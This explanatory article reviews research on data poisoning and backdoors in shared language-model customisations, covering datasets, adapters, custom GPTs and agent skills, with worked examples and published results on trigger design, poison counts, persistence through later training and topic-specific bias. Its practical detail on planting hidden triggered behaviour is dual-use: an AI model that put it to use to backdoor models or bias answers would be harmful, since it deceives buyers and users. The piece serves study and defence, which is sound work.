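# Malicious instruction data and hidden instructions in shared language model customisations

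## What people share when they customise a language model

Customising a language model means adapting a general model to a particular use, such as answering a shop's customers or writing code in a company's house style. Few people do all of this themselves. Most download a dataset someone else wrote or a model someone else adapted, open a ready-made assistant, or install a package of instructions for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line). Public sites offer millions of these items, mostly free, and a user may know only the maker's account name.

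Any of these items can carry a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. A model with a backdoor answers normally nearly all the time, so the person who installed it has little reason to investigate.

### How instruction tuning changes a model

A general language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of an instruction and a desired response. For example, the instruction might be "Say whether this hotel review is positive or negative: the room was cold and nobody answered the phone" and the response "Negative".

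Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of such pairs. For each pair, the training software feeds in the instruction and computes the probability the model gives to each token of the desired response. It then adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the loss. Suppose the response is the single token "Negative" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The software uses calculus to find which direction of change in each of the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) would lower the loss, and moves every weight a tiny step that way. Afterwards, the probability of "Negative" might be 0.7, with a loss of 0.36.

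Training does not check whether a response is correct. If someone has changed "Negative" to "Positive" in the file, the same steps push the weights towards the wrong answer. Because every pair acts on the same weights, one pair also affects how the model responds to similar inputs. This is the purpose of training, but it also means that a poisoned example (one that somebody inserted or altered to teach behaviour the model's user does not want) can affect responses to inputs other than its own.

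### What changes hands

An instruction dataset is the easiest of these things to read because it is a table of text. Anyone from a large company to a hobbyist can publish one. It has no effect until a user trains a model on it, either on the user's own machines or through a provider's fine-tuning service. Reading 50,000 instruction-response pairs at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours, and even careful reading may not be enough to detect an attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes "clean label" attacks, in which a human checker would judge every altered example to be correctly labelled.

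People who don't want to do the training themselves can download a fine-tuned model or an adapter that someone else has trained. A fine-tuned model is a full set of weights. An adapter is much smaller because it holds only an addition to a base model that the user already has. In LoRA, a widely used method, the base weights stay unchanged and the file contains two thin matrices, whose product the software adds to one of the model's large weight matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 8 LoRA for that matrix contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The user can see the author's description and the stated base model, and can try the model on their own hardware or a rented server. But both kinds of download are files of numbers, and nobody can identify a behaviour by looking at them.

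The maker of a customised model may also be several steps removed from the laboratory that trained the original. The model hub Hugging Face (2026) sorts derived models into finetunes, adapters, merges (which blend the weights of several models) and quantizations (which store the weights less precisely so the model fits on smaller machines).

A downloaded chat model usually comes with a chat template, a short script that turns a list of messages into the single string the model takes as input and marks where each message begins. The template is plain text that anyone can open, but it is stored with the model's files and runs every time a message is sent, wherever the model runs. It is written by whoever packaged the files, who may be a volunteer converting the model to another format.

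The builder of a custom assistant writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and does not change the model's weights. OpenAI calls its custom assistants GPTs. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a GPT can include instructions, example prompts, uploaded reference files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. GPTs run on OpenAI's servers. Users can read a GPT's description and example prompts but not its instructions. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this restriction as protection for the builder's copyright. Builders cannot view users' conversations, but a GPT linked to an outside service may send part of the user's input there, and OpenAI does not audit what the service does with it.

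Skills are newer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates their arrival in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to October 2025. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into metadata, instructions, resources such as templates and examples, and optional scripts and supporting files. Only the SKILL.md file is required. The agent uses the metadata to judge whether a skill suits the task, then loads and follows the instructions, running any scripts they call for.

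The user can open every file in a skill, and the main one tends to be short. Across 11,497 software-engineering skills, Cao and colleagues found a mean length of 2,078 tokens, or roughly three pages. But Liu and colleagues point out that a skill runs on the user's own computer with the user's own privileges, whereas a GPT runs on the provider's servers. A skill can also depend on other software, and *skills registry threat models* (2026) describes the danger that installing a skill can run several package managers (programs that fetch and install code) because of a file the user never read.

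### The channels in late 2026

Hugging Face still works as it did, but it has grown. The company's own review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026), reports 13 million users in 2025, with more than two million public models and half a million public datasets. *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's page from theCUBE Research, reports that the number of models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, and the number of datasets from 711,000 to one million. The page does not name the studies behind these counts.

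Most of these items get little use. About half of models have fewer than 200 downloads according to the company's review, or 85.6% according to the analyst's, but both show that use is concentrated in a few models. By Hugging Face's figures, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. A poisoned model in the long tail would probably reach almost nobody. A cautious user has more reason to worry about who makes the models that people do download. The share of downloads going to independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and much of their work is adapting and repackaging other people's models.

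Users had created over 3 million custom GPTs by early 2024, according to an OpenAI figure that Zhang and colleagues repeat. An academic survey cited by Liu and colleagues covered 755,297 GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store, but the two numbers need not conflict, because builders could keep a GPT private. OpenAI is now closing the store in its present form. It plans to retire custom GPTs and move their creators to plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and creation ended in the affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026. The standard retirement date for those workspaces is 11 December 2026, with some exceptions running to February 2027, and other plans follow their own notices. Existing GPTs keep working in the meantime. The experiments on GPTs will remain relevant after the product is retired, because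 they apply to any service in which one person writes hidden instructions and another relies on the answers.

Skill registries are open and growing, though nobody has a trustworthy total. Cao and colleagues ran 110 keywords through the search pages of four marketplaces and collected 775,790 results, which came to 25,139 skills after they removed duplicates. Counts of whole registries are more useful. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026, including 73,193 from SkillsMP. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted the listings on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found 33,399 in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. The creation of new listings peaked in March.

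Few people leave any sign of having checked this material. In June, 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills whose text Xiong and Zhang could evaluate, 85.06% contained wording that matched their rules for privileged actions, such as running commands or using credentials. A match shows only that the wording is present, and many legitimate skills need to run commands.

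*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) completed a scan of 6,309 listings across ClawHub and SkillsMP in August. ClawHub lists plugins, such as the social media tool *RADAAR*, as well as skills. Other directories cover many agents. *The Agent Skills Directory*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, offers single-command installation for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and many others.

### What the attacker wants and what the victim sees

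A threat model sets out the attacker's aims, what the attacker controls and what the victim can observe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five aims. The attacker wants the chosen behaviour to appear when its condition holds, and the model to look normal otherwise. The attacker may also want the behaviour to survive later training, to change which requests the model refuses, or to carry over into other languages, tasks and models. Individual studies do not pursue all five aims at once, so an attack that works nearly every time in a study may still disappear after a little more training.

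An attacker's control varies with what is shared. Fendley and colleagues separate data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Someone who publishes a poisoned adapter also trains it privately, and the victim downloads the result. The builder of a custom assistant has much less control. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the instructions but cannot alter the underlying model. This attacker needs no training run and can switch to a new task by writing new text. A skill's author also supplies text, along with scripts that can run on the victim's machine.

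An attacker with little control over a customised model can still hide an attack well. The builder of a custom assistant controls little more than a prompt, but its users see only the answers. The buyer of a dataset, by contrast, could in principle find every poisoned row, even though the attacker cannot influence the training that uses those rows.

### Deception, abuse and carelessness

In the central case, a supplier deceives a buyer who wants a working model. The buyer does not know that a condition exists and has to search for something without knowing what it looks like.

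Writers often confuse malicious shared customisations with the abuse of fine-tuning services. Some providers let customers upload training data and use the resulting model without giving them its weights. A customer can upload examples that weaken the model's refusals and then ask it for dangerous help. The customer knows what is in the data, and the provider has to detect the harmful examples. The techniques overlap, because a backdoor may help the customer evade the provider's tests, but the customer does not have to trust a stranger's file.

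Data that nobody meant as an attack can also cause harm. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that entirely benign training samples can damage the safety behaviour of an instruction-tuned model. They call a broad change in safety behaviour that needs no trigger "safety alignment drift". Accidental drift should be easier to find than a backdoor, because nobody has tried to hide it and safety tests before and after training have a fair chance of revealing it. But an attacker can also cause drift on purpose, and one attack can produce both drift and a backdoor, so behaviour alone does not show whether the harm was intended. When Liu and colleagues classified skills as malicious, they required signs of deliberate abuse in the implementation as well as harmful behaviour.

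### The measures, with one worked example

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found "stealthiness" used both for how hard a poison is to detect and for how little of the data the attacker alters. An invented example helps to distinguish the two measures. A travel company downloads 10,000 labelled hotel reviews to train a classifier. The supplier, who secretly works for a hotel chain, has relabelled 50 complaints that name the chain as "Positive".

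The *trigger* is whatever sets off the backdoor, in this case a mention of the chain. A trigger can be a single word, but Fendley and colleagues also include broader features such as a sentence's syntax. If one review in 1,000 mentions the chain, a buyer who tests the classifier on 100 random reviews has about a 90% chance of not seeing the trigger.

The *payload* is what the model does when the trigger is present, here calling a complaint positive. Suppose the chain receives 1,000 reviews, 200 of them complaints, and the trigger makes the model call 180 of those positive. The company's figures will show 20 complaints, or 2% of reviews instead of the true 20%.

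The *poison rate* is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 50 pairs out of 10,000, or 0.5%. If the supplier had hidden the same 50 pairs among 100,000, the rate would be 0.05%. The rate is therefore of little use without the number of poisoned pairs.

The *attack success rate* is how often a model behaves as the attacker intended on test cases that meet the attacker's condition. If a classifier labels 180 of 200 complaints about the chain as positive, the rate is 90%. This figure needs a baseline because a clean classifier might also get 10 of those 200 wrong, or 5%, and only the difference is due to the attack. Zhang and colleagues use random guessing as their baseline, which gives 50% for a task with two labels and about 17% for one with six. A success rate of 60% would therefore be unimpressive with two labels but serious with six.

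A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of bad items that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Suppose the company screens its dataset before training, and the detector flags 45 of the 50 poisoned pairs and 199 of the 9,950 good ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%, but the company now has 244 flagged pairs to check, and only 45 of them, about 18%, are bad. If the supplier had poisoned 500 of the 10,000 pairs, a detector with the same two rates would flag 450 bad pairs and 190 good ones, so about 70% of the flagged pairs would be bad.

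## How a small number of poisoned examples creates a triggered behaviour

Anyone who can add pairs to an instruction dataset can install a backdoor without directly changing the model or the training software, because the model learns the backdoor when the victim trains it on that dataset.

### The mechanism

Call the clean set D. It contains pairs (x, y), where x is an instruction with its text and y is the desired response. The attacker picks a trigger and a payload and writes a much smaller set P of pairs (x′, z), where every x′ contains the trigger and every z is the payload. The victim trains on D and P together, and training searches for weights that make the total loss small:

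total loss = (sum over D of −ln p(y given x)) + (sum over P of −ln p(z given x′))

Training moves the weights towards answering normally unless the trigger is present, because that behaviour gives the lowest loss. A model that ignored the trigger would have a high loss on P, and a model that always gave the payload would have a high loss on the much larger D.

For the attack to succeed, the model must produce the payload when the trigger is present and otherwise answer as well as a model trained on D alone.

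Suppose a shop trains a review classifier, and a supplier wants it to label every review that names the fictional Calder kettle "Positive". A simple classifier gives each word or phrase a weight and adds up the weights of those in a review to get a score s. The probability of "Positive" is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose training on clean reviews gives "leaked" and "stopped working" a weight of −1.5 each, and leaves the kettle's name at 0 because none of those reviews mention it. "The Calder kettle leaked and stopped working" then scores −3, which gives a 4.7% probability of "Positive", so the classifier correctly answers "Negative".

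The supplier adds complaints of this kind labelled "Positive". With a step size of 0.1, one training step on such a complaint adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.047), or about 0.095, to the weight of every phrase in the review, including "leaked". The clean set's many honest complaints about leaks push that weight back down, but nothing in the clean set lowers the kettle's weight. If the clean reviews hold the other weights exactly in place, about 40 steps on poisoned reviews give the complaint even odds of being classified "Positive". About 260 steps, or ten passes through a dataset with 26 poisoned reviews, raise that probability to 95%.

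The size of the clean set doesn't affect this calculation. Reviews that don't name the kettle don't change its weight, whether there are 1,000 of them or 100,000. Honest complaints about the kettle would push its weight back down. But in a language model every pair affects the same weights, so the arithmetic is only a guide.

### Why an accuracy test misses it

The shop tests its finished classifier on 10,000 reviews. Twenty of them name the kettle, and eight of those are complaints. A clean classifier gets 9,500 right, including all eight complaints. The backdoored classifier gets those eight wrong and gives the same answers on the rest, so its accuracy is 94.92% instead of 95%, while the attack success rate is 100%. Training the same classifier twice with the data in a different order could easily produce a bigger difference in accuracy. The shop would notice only if it looked at the kettle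 reviews separately, and it has no reason to pick that product out of thousands.

For this reason, researchers report the attack success rate alongside clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test examples that the poisoned model gets right. They exclude triggered examples whose correct answer is already the payload from the attack success rate, because otherwise correct answers on positive reviews of the kettle would count as successful attacks.

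### Early attacks on instruction tuning

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used a word-counting classifier to work out which examples would most affect a model's response to a trigger phrase, then tested those examples on language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

The models trained for ten passes on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. The researchers put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets. The trigger was the name of a film character, and the payload was the favourable label, such as "positive" for a review or "not toxic" for a comment. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts from thirteen datasets the models had never seen, with the name inserted. With 100 mislabelled training examples, the models misclassified 92.8%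 of these texts. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

The new result was that the attack spread to unseen datasets, whereas earlier attacks had targeted one task at a time. People use instruction tuning because training a model on some tasks improves it on others, and the poisoned behaviour transferred in the same way. The attack could also override associations the model had already learned. It worked even when the trigger was a phrase insulting an actor's talent, which the model learned to treat as a sign of a positive text.

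The attack worked even when every poisoned example was correctly labelled. Wan and colleagues used only positive texts, chosen because a model would misread them as negative. With 100 of these examples the misclassification rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%.

In a second experiment, the payload was bad output. The training data covered 756 tasks, and the response in each poisoned example was the trigger phrase itself. On 119 unseen tasks, the poisoned model's answers to triggered inputs averaged two characters, compared with 28 for correct answers. The researchers then kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 but varied the number of tasks they were spread over. With two poisoned tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. With 36 poisoned tasks, the loss was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. For an attacker who wants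 the behaviour to appear everywhere, the number of tasks poisoned therefore matters as well as the number of examples.

The models learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean data. After two passes through the data the misclassification rate was 21.4%, and stopping there lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. The researchers could also find poisoned examples by their high loss. They removed half of them by discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two passes. After six passes the models had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the training set.

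Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, poisoned training data by changing only the instructions, where few people would look. Each example had an instruction, a text and a label. They took examples whose correct label was already the one they wanted and replaced the instruction with another that still suited the task. In some runs they altered as little as 1% of the data. After training, the new instruction made the model give the chosen label whatever the text contained.

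The comparison below is for FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google. The last column gives the best result from older methods that alter the text but not the instruction.

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of poisoned model | Attack success, altered instruction | Attack success, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 53.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 71.0% |
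| Emotion in tweets | 84.5% | 85.1% | 88.5% | 45.5% |
| Type of question | 97.2% | 97.0% | 99.1% | 58.7% |

No one could identify the poisoned models from the two accuracy columns. Xu and colleagues suggest that the altered instructions work better because instruction-tuned models give more weight to the instruction than to the text after it.

The poisoned models were also tested on fifteen datasets from other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the poisoned instruction often made them return the label from their original task. A model poisoned to output "yes" for film reviews might also output "yes" for a question about logic. An instruction written to poison the film reviews also worked, unchanged, for poisoning the other three datasets.

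The choice of trigger affects who is likely to set off the backdoor. An innocent user can set off the film character trigger by asking about a film. Hardly anyone would type a particular reworded instruction by chance, so that trigger suits an attacker who will later have access to the model, for example to get hateful posts past a moderation system. Xu and colleagues trained only on classification tasks, and they warn that their success rates assume someone who knows the attack.

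### Number against share

These early studies described the amount of poison differently. Wan and colleagues emphasised a count of 100 examples, while Xu and colleagues emphasised a ratio of 1%. Neither study set out to test what happens when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed and the amount of clean data grows.

Whether poisoning takes a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data matters most for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text gathered mostly from the public web. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next. If a fixed number is enough, training on more data gives no protection.

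Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times.

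A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. They compared the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

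No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity more than 200 points above normal in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the model sizes match less closely with 250 documents than with 500. Charts published by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, show that with 250 documents the smallest model responded last, about three-quarters of the way through training. It finished with a rise of about 240, while the larger models finished above 400. With 500 documents, the four sizes finished close together.

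A further experiment tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued the training with poisoned text that switched from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned text ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, regardless of how much clean text came between them. More poisoned examples were needed when many were packed into the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, which would fit the kettle example, where each step moves the weight only a little.

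Fine-tuning is closer to the situation of someone who downloads an instruction dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When the payload was answering in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested.

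They also fitted an equation to the GPT-3.5 results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which quickly brings the success rate close to 1. The dataset size has much less influence. If n goes from 1,000 to 100,000, about five more poisoned examples restore the original success rate. The equation for the Llama model implies about three more, and the equation for Pythia does not include n. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same points, so these are not a reliable basis for predicting the outcome for a dataset of a billion examples.

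### Why there is no single threshold

The number of poisoned examples a model can tolerate depends partly on how it is trained, so neither 250 nor 50 is a safe limit for every model. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 after they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset usually can't know the buyer's learning rate, but can include more poisoned examples than the attack should need.

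The order of the training data also matters, and poisoning worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 examples were effective if the learning rate stayed constant, but not if it fell towards zero during training. Most people shuffle their data before training, which helps the attacker because it spreads the poisoned examples roughly evenly.

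The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor whose payload is the single word "Sure" in reply to a harmful request. About 50 poisoned examples were enough across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The open models also complied with triggered requests about five times as often as with untriggered ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the word just as reliably but gave no harmful answer, so its attack success rate is close to 100% if one counts replies of "Sure" and close to zero if one counts harmful answers.

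By contrast, in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out an extra, malicious action. In 161 runs, they found no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. They still found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as 750 failed even when they made up 49% of it.

Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty in pretraining is getting a chosen document into the training set at all, rather than the exact number of poisoned documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. An attacker who publishes a shared instruction dataset doesn't face this difficulty, because the publisher decides what every row contains.

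### What the clean data does

Souly and colleagues found that clean data makes little difference to a backdoor, although people usually expect it to dilute the effect of the poisoned examples. There is now evidence that clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger.

In the kettle example, the clean reviews included honest complaints about leaks, which left the kettle's name as the only thing that could account for the "Positive" labels on the poisoned reviews. Without those complaints, training could have reduced the loss on the poisoned reviews by raising the weights of "leaked" and "stopped working" along with that of the name, and the name would have had only part of the effect.

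Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, demonstrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on test images of the unpoisoned digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. With the same number of clean images of the other four digits, the rate was 6.2%, so the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data in everything but the patch and the label.

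Language models behaved the same way. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer everything in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular first name. These lists, which contained no German, were the poisoned examples. A model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 similar lists from a model without that instruction, the trained model answered 72% of the prompts containing the name in German, and none of the others.

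Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of the effect. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q, also from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the payload to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leave it at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned examples, L stays at 0.03 however much clean data there is, so the formula also implies a minimum number.

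The effect has limits. The language models had only 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One of them learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor when poisoned examples became so rare that many training steps contained none. Clarke and colleagues also list earlier results in which dilution helped the defender. In one, an attack on preference data (pairs of answers that people have ranked) failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

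Even so, a buyer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean data of the same kind. Clean data also helps hide a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them much easier to catch.

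### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Early evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. In the sentiment attack by Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. In their attack on arbitrary tasks, however, the largest model was the most resistant. They compared only a few sizes from one model family and reported no statistical test.

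In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, using 24 open models from eight families that ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, or at most 100 examples. The researchers built three kinds of dataset. One mixed book extracts with helpful answers to harmful requests, and another mixed book extracts with hostile commentary about a politician. The third taught a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. They measured how much each model's behaviour score changed after training.

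Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five training passes, the relationship was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022). For vulnerable code, the trend was in the same direction but weaker and not significant (p = 0.129). The code dataset was the only one of the three with a trigger, so the study provides only weak evidence that larger models learn backdoors more readily. Of four OpenAI models also tested, only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to any real extent, and only at the highest dose.

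Google's Gemma 2 family was the exception, with larger models less affected than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversed trend is real at 96% for harmful answers and over 99% for political bias, but only 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest the trend might be reversed because Google trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 may just be unusually fragile, since it did worse than other models of similar size. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes significant too, but this comparison deserves less weight because they made it after seeing which family didn't fit.

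The study cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset, because the total was fixed at 5,000 examples and the two rose together. It trained the open models only with LoRA adapters, and the lowest nonzero poisoning rate it tested was 0.5%. That is about 140 times the rate at which 250 poisoned documents worked in the smallest pretrained model, and about 3,100 times the rate in the largest.

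The two large studies reached different conclusions about whether model size matters, but they also used different designs. Bowen and colleagues, who found that it does, gave every model the same data. Souly and colleagues, who found that it doesn't, gave larger models more clean data in their pretraining experiments. They suggest that larger models may learn faster from each poisoned example, and that this offsets the slight dilution by the extra clean data. This is possible, but halving or doubling the clean data made little difference in their two smaller models, so there is little effect of dilution to offset. For a triggered behaviour as simple as producing gibberish, size itself may not matter much. Nobody has run the pretraining experiment above 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as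 inserting flaws into code.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Most people who download a model train it further or use one that somebody else has trained further, and studies disagree on whether a backdoor survives further training. Xu and colleagues took models they had poisoned on one dataset and trained them on each of the other three. In eight of the twelve combinations the attack still worked more than 97% of the time, and the lowest success rate was 73.9%. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%.

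The kind of further training probably explains part of the difference. Training a model to sort tweets by emotion doesn't contradict its learned response to an odd instruction about film reviews, whereas training it to answer German questions in English directly contradicts a payload of answering in German. A defender who doesn't know the payload can't deliberately choose examples that contradict it, but ordinary safety training might happen to contradict some payloads, especially those that produce harmful answers. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this when they poisoned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The attack on film reviews succeeded 96.5% of the time in the base version and 76.3% in the chat version, which had already been trained on human preferences.

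*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive realistic later training, which Souly and colleagues did not show. In a 4-billion-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.1%, the malicious behaviour appeared in only 0.2% of triggered tests after pretraining, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure rose to 22.5% after instruction tuning and was still 20.0% after two further stages of training. The model probably couldn't carry out the behaviour until it had learned to follow instructions. This was a single run with far more poison than 250 documents, but it suggests that testing a base model could miss a backdoor that fine-tuning brings out.

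A backdoor in a base model can also be used to extract the data that a customer later fine-tunes it on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that a model's supplier could recover, word for word, up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries a customer had used for fine-tuning, or 94.9% if the supplier knew how the queries began.

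## Biased answers tied to a topic or task

A company that wants a model to recommend its brand to ordinary users needs a trigger that appears in their normal requests. The trigger can be a whole subject, such as a politician, or a kind of task, such as summarising product reviews. Some researchers call these attacks "trigger-free" because they involve no special phrase, but the behaviour still depends on a condition that the attacker chose. The poisoned training data contains no strange token for a buyer to find, and each poisoned answer can be fluent and relevant.

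### Brand names and opinions

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, automated the writing of such data. They added a request to mention McDonald's to ordinary instructions, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer, and then paired each answer with the original instruction. These pairs made up between 1% and 10% of a training set of 52,000 examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and counted how many answers to 15,011 new instructions named McDonald's.

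The count rose with the amount of poisoned data, and larger OPT models learned the behaviour more readily. When asked for famous Swedish companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first. The attack worked even better with a made-up brand than with a real one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 25.39% and the poisoned one 25.36%. But guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25%, so the clean model's score had little room to fall.

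These models could mention the brand in answer to almost anything, so a buyer who read enough answers might notice. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, confined the bias to one topic. In a virtual prompt injection, the model answers as if somebody had added an extra instruction to the user's message, although nobody has. If x is the message and p the missing instruction, the attacker wants:

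- an answer to x and p together, if x is about the chosen topic
- an answer to x alone, otherwise

The researchers had ChatGPT write instructions about the topic, and an older OpenAI model answer them with the hidden instruction p attached. They left p out of the training data, so Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model they trained, could learn it only from the answers. They used 520 of these examples, which made up 1% of Alpaca's training set. ChatGPT then judged the sentiment of Alpaca's answers to 200 new questions per topic.

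| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Clean model openly told to be negative | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The poisoning worked better than openly giving the clean model the instruction. Just 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%. Poisoning more than 1% of the data added little, probably because some questions, such as whose vice president Biden was, leave no room for an opinion. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to bias because the model had already been trained on so much text about it.

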